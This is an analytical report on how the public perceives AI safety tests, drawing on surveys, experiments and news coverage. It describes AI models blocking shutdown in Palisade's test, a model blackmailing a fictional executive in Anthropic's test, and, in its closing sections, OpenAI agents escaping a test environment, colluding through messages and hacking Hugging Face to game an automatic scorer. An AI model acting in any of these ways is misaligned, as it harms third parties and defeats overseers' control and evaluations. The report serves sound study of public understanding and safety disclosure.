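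People do not consistently see more intelligent AI as safer. In three of the five main studies, greater intelligence did not noticeably change how dangerous the AI seemed. In another, it made the AI seem slightly less dangerous. In the last, participants expected the same breakthrough to make the AI both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Myers and Everett suggest that people expect a smarter machine to have better intentions but also know that it could do more.

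Most Wisconsin respondents denied that generative AI can tell right from wrong, but they were judging systems they knew. Myers and Everett measured what people infer when told that a system is very intelligent, so the two results need not conflict. Developers tell the public that each new model is very intelligent. A reader who believes this could find it especially disturbing that an advanced model blackmailed someone, because the story contradicts what they had assumed about the model's motives. In the last study, the people who expected the largest gains in moral motivation also tended to expect less danger. It is not known whether a story about a deceptive model undoes that reassurance.

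Myers and Everett mention evidence that more capable models match human moral judgements better, but they attribute this to safety training, which a developer could cut back or a user could remove. The models in *PropensityBench* showed little such link. People who expect a smarter model to behave better may often be right about a particular product, but because of its safety training rather than its intelligence.

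The participants were UK users of Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Pauketat and colleagues gave their 2024 survey to Prolific users and to a more representative American sample, and found that the Prolific users saw less risk from AI and were less likely to think that sentient AI exists (11%, against 17%). Danger ratings in such studies may therefore be lower than the general public's would be. Comparisons between descriptions are more reliable, because the same kind of participant read each one.

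### One shutdown test, two readings

The surveys suggest that some people think of AI as a tool and others as an agent that acts on its own aims, and that these views lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. In Palisade's test, OpenAI's o3 blocked the shutdown of its computer in 7 of 100 runs when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 when the prompt did not mention shutdown.

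A reader who thinks of AI as a tool might see a headline saying that o3 refused an order to shut down. Because tools can't refuse, the reader would conclude that the program malfunctioned or that the testers rigged the result. Much of this is correct. The testers invented the situation, adding one sentence to the instructions removed most of the behaviour, and training that rewards finished tasks could explain the rest even if the model has no wish to survive.

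However, the model disobeyed its instructions in those 7 runs, so it was not limited to doing what people told it. "Malfunction" also suggests a crash or a random error, which does not fit a model that disabled the one mechanism that would have interrupted its work. Someone who sees this as a simple fault may expect a clearer instruction to fix it, but in Palisade's later experiments clearer wording did not always work.

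A reader who thinks of AI as an agent understands the headline to mean that a creature does not want to die. This reader takes the disobedience seriously and usefully expects that, in other situations, a system pursuing a goal may work around obstacles, including a person's instructions. A reader can expect this without believing that the system has feelings.

Lay readers mistakenly attribute resistance to shutdown in Palisade's test to a desire to survive. The basic version of the test did not threaten the model with deletion. Claude Opus 4 never interfered with a shutdown in Palisade's test, although it readily blackmailed an executive in Anthropic's. The best evidence for a survival motive is that models resisted more when Palisade warned them that they would "never run again", though they may have recognised that warning as fiction.

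The tool reader most needs to know that the prompt told o3 to allow the shutdown. For the agent reader, it is more important to know that o3 complied in the other 93 runs and that some companies' models always complied when told to allow shutdown. A short article that gives only one of these facts will correct one reader and confirm what the other already thought.

Most people probably hold some mixture of the two mental models, as the person who called AI a thinking computer did. The two readings are also inferred from what people say about AI in general. Nobody seems to have sorted readers by their mental model, shown them a shutdown story and recorded how they explained it. The closest evidence is about where these mental models come from. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) used short videos that presented language models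 as machines, tools or companions, and the companion version changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. The way a news story introduces an AI system might have a similar effect.

### Ready-made stories and dreaded hazards

Science fiction gives readers a familiar plot for news about AI systems resisting shutdown. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL, kills members of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. Someone who knows that plot can read a headline about a model blocking its shutdown and assume that the model fears death and will turn violent. Anthropic blamed similar stories for its model's blackmail, so the same fiction may have influenced both the model's behavior and readers' interpretation of it.

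Fearful stories about AI are common. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a British study of AI narratives that identified four hopeful and four fearful themes, and found that most of the eight caused more anxiety than hope. The effect of such stories on people's judgement is much less clear. Pauketat and colleagues asked how often people read or watch anything about robots and AI, and their analysis implies that those who did so more often saw *less* threat from AI, other things being equal. But the question combined films and comics with news and journal papers, so the result provides little evidence about fiction. A proper experiment would show some people a film about a rebellious machine and others a different film, then have both groups read about a safety test and compare their answers.

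Research on other hazards suggests another reason these stories alarm people. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles on many characteristics. The ratings fell largely along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unfamiliarity is high when a hazard is new and hard to observe, and scientists understand it poorly. People judged dreaded hazards to be much riskier, often regardless of how many people they killed each year. Unfamiliarity also affected how risky people judged a hazard to be, but less than dread did.

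An AI that escapes human control would score high on both dimensions, so the theory predicts strong fear. This is plausible, but there is little evidence about whether the theory holds for AI. Working in Slovic's tradition, Brauner and colleagues asked 1,100 German adults to rate possible developments in AI over the next ten years for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value, and converted the ratings to scales from −100 to 100. They did not ask about dread or familiarity, so their study cannot show whether either drives fear of AI.

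Their figures show that the most catastrophic outcome does not automatically seem the riskiest. The public rated the personal risk of "AI supervises our private life" at 67 and that of "AI destroys humanity" at 42. People may have rated extinction lower because they thought it unlikely, whereas they could easily imagine surveillance. As for unfamiliarity, Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Regular use evidently does not remove the worry, although using a chatbot does not necessarily make people familiar with the dangers that safety tests look for.

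### Where experts and the public differ

Brauner and colleagues also put their scenarios to 119 academic AI experts. Overall, the experts rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. The table shows five of the 71 scenarios. A negative likelihood means that the group leaned towards "will not happen".

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
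|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 | 27 | 51 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| knows everything about me | 35 | 44 | 74 | 61 |

The public and the experts disagreed mainly about whether loss of control will happen. The public leaned towards yes and the experts towards no, and their answers were 42 points apart, compared with 13 points for their ratings of the risk. The next three rows show the same pattern. However, the experts saw more personal risk than the public did in an AI that knows everything about them.

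In Brauner and colleagues' table, experts rated AI destroying humanity and AI seeing humans as a threat more negatively than the public did. The experts gave them overall values of −81 and −78, while the public gave both about −43. The paper's text mistakenly says that the public felt more negative about these outcomes. The gap could partly reflect the experts' greater use of the ends of the scales, but the figures do not support the idea that experts worry less because they care less about the outcome.

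Each expert rated only 15 scenarios, so each row has ratings from about 25 experts, and small differences in the table mean little. The experts also don't represent everyone who studies AI. The researchers found many of them through their own contacts, 77 of the 119 were from Germany, and 11 claimed only basic knowledge of the field. Few are likely to run safety tests professionally.

The American survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which included 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, found a similar difference in caution. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, compared with 17% of the researchers. The two groups were much closer in their forecasts of when such AI might exist. The median estimate of the chance that it already existed was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public. For 2034, the medians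 were 25% and 30%.

The Rutgers scores show that the public has plenty to learn about AI, but lack of knowledge may not explain the whole gap between the public and experts. Experts may also see less risk because people who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it. In the German study, risk also counted for less in the experts' overall verdict on AI than in the public's, which is a difference in priorities rather than information. Some earlier studies that Brauner and colleagues review found more trust in AI among people who knew more about technology, but another found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. Learning exactly how the shutdown test worked could therefore make a reader either more or less worried.

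## How warnings change opinions in experiments

An experiment can show whether alarming stories about AI cause fear if researchers randomly assign what people read and then compare their answers. A survey that finds more fear among readers of such stories cannot show this, because people who already worry about AI may seek them out. The few randomized experiments on AI warnings suggest that a short text can modestly shift people's stated views. None isolates the effect of a safety test, but in one, some participants read part of Anthropic's blackmail report.

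### Five reading packets

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the common complaint that words such as "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public about AI. Between January and May 2026, they used Prolific to collect 900 responses from people in the United States who had no training in computer science. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a seven- to eight-page packet of three articles. The researchers also tested whether people had understood the articles and dropped anyone with fewer than seven correct answers out of nine, which left 815.

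Participants were randomly assigned to read one of five packets. Two packets explained large language models, and two explained recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. Each topic had one version with anthropomorphic language and one without. For example, an anthropomorphic version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers made the text less anthropomorphic by choosing less human verbs or describing the AI as a tool that people use, and they tried to keep the facts the same.

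The fifth packet consisted of warnings, which the researchers left in their original wording. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to speak about the dangers, and Anthropic's account of its blackmail study.

The questions before and after the reading covered responsibility for harm caused by AI, loss of control, the replacement of doctors, teachers and other workers, the value of safety testing, and AI's overall effect on society. From the answers, Hou and colleagues calculated 13 outcomes and a Bayes factor for each. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the answers are if the text had an effect than if it had none. The researchers treat values above 3 as moderate evidence of an effect, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values below one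 third as evidence against an effect. Values between one third and 3 are inconclusive.

### Human-sounding words made little difference

With the two subjects combined, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of anthropomorphic wording for 12 of the 13 outcomes. The result was inconclusive for the other outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The table shows the change in average answers on the three outcomes that matter most for safety tests. Each scale had five points, so the largest possible change is four. A plus sign means more agreement that people may lose control of AI, more confidence in safety testing, or a better opinion of AI's effect on society.

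| Packet | Readers | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anthropomorphic | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, not anthropomorphic | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, anthropomorphic | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, not anthropomorphic | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Warnings | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

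On these outcomes, the two versions of a packet never differed by more than about an eighth of a point. But the experiment is better at ruling out a large effect than a small one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must assume how large an effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of around half a point on the five-point scales, larger than even the warnings produced. When they halved that assumption as a check, the evidence favoured no effect on two outcomes instead of seven for language models, and on three instead of ten for recommendation systems. All the others became inconclusive. They say a small effect may exist, or may build up as people read such language for months.

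The result also does not show how words such as "refused" and "sabotaged" affect readers of a story about a shutdown test. The anthropomorphic packets described models as thinking, learning and understanding, but did not give a machine a motive for defying anyone. The researchers did not ask participants whether AI has a mind, so their result does not conflict with the experiment on videos that presented language models as companions.

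Hubinger defended anthropomorphic language partly because he thought lay readers would struggle with papers that avoid it. The number of people excluded is weak evidence for his view. Of the 200 responses to each language-model packet, the researchers excluded 38 for the version without such language and 25 for the version with it. However, that gap could be due to chance, and there was almost no gap for the recommendation packets, where the numbers were 10 and 9.

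### Explicit warnings did change opinions

After reading the warnings, people had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of 147,324) and less confidence in safety testing (36.87). A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not its size. On average, opinions of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, which is a tenth of the scale's range and less than half the distance between "neutral" and "slightly negative".

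Hou and colleagues compared the warnings group's answers before and after reading, rather than comparing the group with a separate control group. People can change their answers because they answer twice or guess what the researchers hope to find. But the other four groups also answered the same questions twice, and their opinions of AI's effect on society and of safety testing rose slightly, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain why both fell among people who read the warnings.

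Confidence in testing may have fallen because readers saw a passage about Volkswagen cheating in emissions tests, with a warning that an AI could likewise behave differently when people are testing it. On average, readers did not gain confidence in testing from Anthropic's report, even though the company's testers had found the blackmail before anyone knew of a real case. This should interest developers who publish alarming results to show that they test carefully.

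The result for loss of control was inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.682, probably because the questions changed between the two measurements. Before reading, participants considered fairly mild statements, such as that people may become overly reliant on AI. Afterwards they considered much stronger ones, such as that people may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Agreement fell in all five groups, as one would expect with stronger statements, so a simple before-and-after comparison could easily hide a rise in concern.

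Agreement fell least in the warnings group. The questions changed in the same way for everyone, so one can compare the groups' changes, although Hou and colleagues do not report a test of this comparison. A rough calculation from their published averages and p-values suggests that the gap between the warnings group and readers of the recommendation packets is much too large to be due to chance. The gap with readers of the language-model packets is about a fifth of a point, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 30. The warnings therefore probably raised concern about losing control, but confirming this would require a new experiment with the same questions before and after.

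The subject of a packet also seems to have mattered more than its wording. Agreement about loss of control fell by roughly 0.7 points among people who read about recommendation systems and by about half as much among those who read about language models. The language-model packets also contained hints of danger. Both included an article about how poorly researchers understand these models, and the anthropomorphic version mentioned work on stopping "a hypothetical superintelligence from going rogue".

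Hou and colleagues' printed results also do not support their claim that the warnings led participants to use more anthropomorphic phrases. Before and after reading, participants described a picture of a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and a language model counted these phrases. Hou and colleagues report "strong evidence" of an increase, but they print a Bayes factor of 2.671 and class anything below 3 as inconclusive in their appendix. The appendix's tables of results do not include the writing task, so readers cannot tell whether the figure is a misprint. The picture also changed between rounds, which may have affected what people wrote.

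Participants gave all these answers shortly after reading, in one sitting that lasted 38 minutes on average, so the results don't show what they thought a week later. They were younger than the American public, with a median age of 37, and Prolific users tend to see less risk in AI than other Americans do.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics object to warnings about human extinction because they expect speculative dangers to distract people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 participants. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 people in the US, the second in May with 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and the third in June with 4,800 in the US.

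Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, in points on each scale.

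| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

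Hoes and Gilardi corrected their results because they tested dozens of hypotheses, which made some effects likely to appear by chance alone. After the correction, only the two figures in the first row and the +0.18 below them remained statistically significant. The existential headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. The third experiment also used a longer scale, from 1 to 10, on which the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after the correction.

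If extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, the figures for present harms should be negative, but only one is. In the second experiment, people who saw existential headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the larger third experiment, the difference was small and positive. The article's title therefore claims slightly more than the data support. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in the text, where they say they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

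People's existing views also make existential warnings less likely to distract them from present harms. In every group of the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally. The ranking looks similar in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans for the website Clearer Thinking. Of 16 possible concerns about AI, respondents worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control.

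Travis M. also found that a rating of AI's dangers to society is a poor measure of personal fear. 55% of respondents expressed high concern about AI's effects on society, but only 35% did about its effects on their own lives. Only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. The question on society in the packet experiment and the ratings of AI's capabilities in the headline experiments don't measure whether a reader feels personally threatened.

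### Which messages people say would make them act

People can accept a warning without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that might lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative. They write as advocates who want the public to press for rules on AI. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 people in the US about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

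Messages about existential risk scored lowest, and those about jobs and children scored highest. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, and the researchers calculated scores from these choices. This method stops people from calling everything very important, but it can only rank messages against one another. Respondents had to pick a most and a least compelling message even if all four alarmed them or none moved them.

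Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure people's fear before and after reading the messages, or count petition signatures, so the scores do not show that warnings about extinction fail to frighten people or that messages about jobs would get many people to sign a petition. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single unpopular one can lower the theme's average. In the mental health theme, respondents disliked a message about AI as a therapist. Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two messages as best and as worst about equally often.

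In their paper's summary, Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics", but it ranked last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. To explain this weak result, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that no direct experiment shows these mechanisms at work in warnings about AI.

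The other experiments are evidence against the strongest version of the first explanation, that people simply reject messages about mass death. The warnings packet and the existential headlines both moved people's answers toward the warning. Most likely, the findings differ because reading a warning can change someone's estimate of a danger without making that danger their main reason to act. That fits national polls in which people call AI worrying but rank it low among problems.

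Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when leading researchers and executives signed a statement about it, but stayed very low. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more in August 2025, after news reports about the death of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. This suggests that a story about one identifiable victim can attract more interest than a warning about a risk to everyone, though search figures are volatile and do not show what people thought. The blackmail test also has an identifiable victim, but he is fictional, and it is hard to guess how much that matters to readers.

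### Three minutes of reading and a figure of 79%

Wilson, who argues for a mass movement to slow AI down, reports a far more dramatic result on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people concerned about AI risk write. His pilot study tested whether short texts could win people over. One hundred people each read one of four texts about catastrophic risk, taking three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned, and about as many said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation.

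The figure counts everyone who reported any increase. Most of them chose the milder answer, and 21% of all participants described themselves as "much more concerned". The larger problem is that Wilson asked readers to judge how the text had affected them, but did not ask how concerned they had been beforehand. People do not remember their earlier opinions precisely, and someone who has just read a warning can easily guess which answer the writer would like. Twenty of the hundred participants were Wilson's friends and relatives, who may have been more inclined than others to give that answer.

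The pilot also had no control group. If another hundred people had read a neutral explanation of how chatbots work, some of them might have reported more concern too, and only the difference between the groups would show the warning's effect. In the packet experiment, even people who read neutral explanations gave somewhat different answers the second time.

The effect size of 0.228 that Wilson cites to support his conclusion measures how much the groups reading the four texts differed from one another. He interprets it as a moderate shift in concern, but it doesn't measure how much readers' concern changed, and the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. He acknowledges the small sample and calls the study a pilot. It gives a reason to run a proper experiment, though the more careful experiments suggest it would find a smaller effect than "79% became more concerned"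 implies.

### No experiment on test reports alone

No published experiment appears to have measured how lay readers' views change after they see only a report, headline or clip about a blackmail or shutdown test. The closest substitute is the third article in Hou and colleagues' warnings packet.

That excerpt gave readers more context than most people get. They learned that the company's emails were fictional, that Anthropic had designed artificial scenarios to stress-test its models, and that it knew of no such case in real use. One comprehension question was about the kind of experiments the researchers had run, and the correct answer was artificial simulations. Most of the group probably understood that the blackmail was staged, since 97 of the 100 people passed the comprehension test as a whole, but the group's opinion of AI still got worse on average.

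It is impossible to say how much Anthropic's report contributed to that, because the same people had just read that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons and that a founder of the field partly regretted his life's work. Readers of the excerpt learned that models "sometimes" chose blackmail, but not how often, or how widely the rates differed between models. It is unknown whether such numbers calm or alarm people.

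The headline experiments are closer to the way most people encounter test results, but their headlines warned of what AI might one day do to humanity. A test report describes what a model has already done. Readers may find that more convincing than a prediction, or they may dismiss it because the testers made up the situation. The experiments also ran a year before the blackmail and shutdown stories appeared, so participants had not yet heard of an AI that resisted its replacement.

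A direct experiment would be fairly easy to run. To test reactions to Palisade's result, researchers could randomly assign each person to read one of four texts: the headline saying that the model "refused", a headline saying that it blocked the shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, a short article that also describes the maths problems and the instructions, or an unrelated technology story. Everyone would then answer the same questions about what had happened, how likely people are to lose control of AI, and how worried they are for themselves. Repeating the questions some weeks later would show whether any difference lasts.

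The required sample sizes are modest. If people's answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, a study with about 250 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a quarter-point difference, the size of the effect Hoes and Gilardi found. It would take about 1,000 people per group to have the same chance of detecting a difference half that size, which is about how much the wording of the language-model packets might have changed views on loss of control.

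## Whether people believe the warnings

People who read about an alarming test usually also learn who published it. When Anthropic reports that its model blackmailed a fictional executive, readers have to guess why the company would publish that. Those who expect companies to hide their faults may take the report seriously because the admission seems to be against Anthropic's interests, while those who think fear helps companies sell AI may discount it.

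### How few people trust AI companies

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 74% of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none and 29% had "not so much"). Another 21% had some trust, and 3% had a lot.

Anthropic (2026) reported an even lower figure from its own survey, in which only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies with decisions about the development and use of the technology. The polling firm YouGov collected answers online from 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. AI companies came last among the institutions in the survey, behind state and local government (19%), the federal government and international bodies (20% each), and independent experts (43%).

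The two surveys used different questions, so they do not show that trust rose between late 2025 and September 2026. A person can think a chief executive is fairly honest and still not want that executive to decide how society uses AI. The other 85% in Anthropic's survey include people who skipped the question or did not know, so not all of them expressed distrust.

Distrust is also older than the blackmail and shutdown tests, though the tests may have added to it. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, cites an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. More recently, Gallup (2026) found Americans less likely than before to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

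None of these figures measures whether people believe a company that reports a danger in its own product. Someone may distrust a company's judgement and still believe its bad news. For example, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 US adults in the spring of that year. One question quoted Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, as saying that AI is much more dangerous than nuclear warheads, then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. His warnings resonated with many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about.

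Distrust could make a warning more frightening to people who believe in the danger, because they also think the wrong people are in charge of it. Slingshot Strategies found that most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart. People may therefore be as suspicious of a careful report from one company as they are of a careless claim from another.

### Candour, marketing or a bid for regulation

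Days after the blackmail result became public, *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) defended Anthropic's decision to publish it. Goldman, a journalist, called the report transparent and argued that hiding such results would breed mistrust and make the risks harder to address. She also described a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Other developers might conclude from this backlash that disclosing less is safer.

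Michael Gerstenhaber, who led product work on Anthropic's AI platform, had told Goldman before the launch that sharing safety standards puts pressure on every laboratory to improve. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top". Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the AI institute AI2, offered a narrower defence. He thinks the people who need this information are those who follow AI closely, and he accepts that they are a small minority. That is a good reason to publish a technical report, but it doesn't settle how everyone else should learn what the report means.

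In April 2026 Anthropic presented a model it said was too powerful for anyone but selected partners to use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeated his warning about a "serious employment crisis". Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026). Soon afterwards, OpenAI released a security tool and restricted access to it too, as Fast Company Middle East pointed out. Altman could still be right about Anthropic, but OpenAI evidently saw a reason for such limits.

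Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) explains how warnings might help AI companies attract investors. If AI is immensely powerful and dangerous, it seems that only a few companies can build it safely, and investors may want to own part of one. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the executives' warnings as partly fundraising, partly "justifying their existence", and some ego. Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives attribute the warnings to genuine concern.

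The marketing explanation fits some warnings better than others. A claim that a model can find security flaws that experts miss also advertises the model's abilities. A report that a model leaks its employer's secrets is much weaker advertising, especially for Anthropic, which earns about 80% of its revenue from businesses, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. The blackmail report could still have helped Anthropic's reputation for honesty, but it risked putting off business customers, who have good reason to avoid an assistant that might blackmail their managers.

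In November 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, suspected a political motive behind Anthropic's announcement that it had stopped a largely automated cyberattack. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, quotes him as saying that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were scaring everyone with "dubious studies". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. LeCun feared rules that would drive out open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta had released such models, so he had a stake in the matter too.

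Anthropic openly supports regulation. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI safety rules. When it announced its trust survey, it also mentioned its proposals to require independent testing and give the government power to block dangerous systems. These rules would apply to Anthropic too, but a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can meet the costs more easily than a small developer can. The proposals are therefore consistent with both sincere concern and LeCun's suspicion.

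Other critics call Anthropic's approach "safety theater", meaning it looks good but guarantees nothing. Amodei rejected this on the CBS programme 60 Minutes, which also showed the blackmail test to a large audience. "So some of the things just can be verified now", he said, while other predictions would depend on the future. This is a fair answer for the blackmail result, since outsiders could run similar scenarios on the same models, but a weaker one for a forecast of mass unemployment. Rogelberg also reports that Amodei later admitted Anthropic is under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure", which is a reason to want outside checks even if he is sincere.

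Testers can choose a scenario for its effect and still report the result honestly. The unnamed Anthropic researcher quoted by Willison hoped the blackmail exercise would make the risk salient to people "who had never thought about it before". That wish to persuade explains why the testers preferred a dramatic scenario, but it doesn't change whether Claude Opus 4 sent the messages.

By September 2026, the companies no longer seemed to gain much from public fear. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described AI laboratories as in "full panic" over public opinion. A junior employee who had spent four months at Anthropic had just warned that AI could end humanity, and the warning drew 142 million views on X. A junior employee has less to gain from selling AI than a chief executive does, which may have made the warning more credible, but the view count does not show how many people believed it.

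### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, running them as agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

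OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI. The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible.

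This attack differs from the blackmail test in ways that affect how far readers can believe it. The servers belonged to a real company, and nobody at OpenAI had written a story in which an AI attacks Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face also notified law enforcement (The National, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July. Because the victim was the first to report the attack publicly, readers did not have to take OpenAI's word that it had happened.

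The Hugging Face attack is weaker evidence about how often such things happen. It happened once, whereas in the 2025 blackmail study Anthropic ran each condition 100 times and could compare a threatened model with an unthreatened one. Dividing 700 by 1,200 does not show that an OpenAI agent attacks another company 58% of the time, because OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and most never joined the message board. The agents also influenced each other, so their actions were not independent trials. During the busiest phase of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

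It also gives little support to the idea that machines want to survive. The agents were trying to pass a test, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. As in the blackmail scenario, many of the agents had no legitimate way to succeed. But OpenAI had not removed the legitimate solutions to see whether the agents would attack someone, and the harm spread beyond the test. In 2025 Anthropic could say that it knew of no such misbehaviour in real deployments. The Hugging Face incident does not strictly contradict that, because these agents were not yet working for customers, but after it people could no longer assume that misbehaviour during a test harms only fictional people.

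Some people called even this a publicity stunt. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Bluesky user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch" from a company that depends on investment. Platformer called this ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, the models had hacked one of its partners, and the company had not noticed for days. The AI safety commentator Robert Miles, quoted in Weiß's *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* (2026), argued that no company would advertise a product by saying that it sometimes commits serious crimes.

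Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, made a better objection. He told Straight Arrow News, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's disclosure was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He did not dispute the attack, only how the company presented it. In its August account, for instance, OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company "and for the world" and adds that other developers' models will soon have similar abilities. This may be true, but it also draws attention away from OpenAI's own mistakes.

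The same account contains admissions that are hard to explain as advertising. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. These admissions came only in late August. In July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had described growing calls for fuller disclosure, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for "radical transparency" (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

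OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, within limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices and took no payment. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators stated that, apart from the cases they marked, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. So their report is good evidence about what the agents did that week, but it cannot confirm OpenAI's account of the earlier warning signs or of its response.

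### From executives' warnings to a real attack

The best evidence on how lay people react to the incident comes from focus groups. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people listen to a message and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The firm was looking for a persuasive case for AI safety rules.

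Both scripts moved from present problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, to future catastrophes and then to regulation. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophes because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

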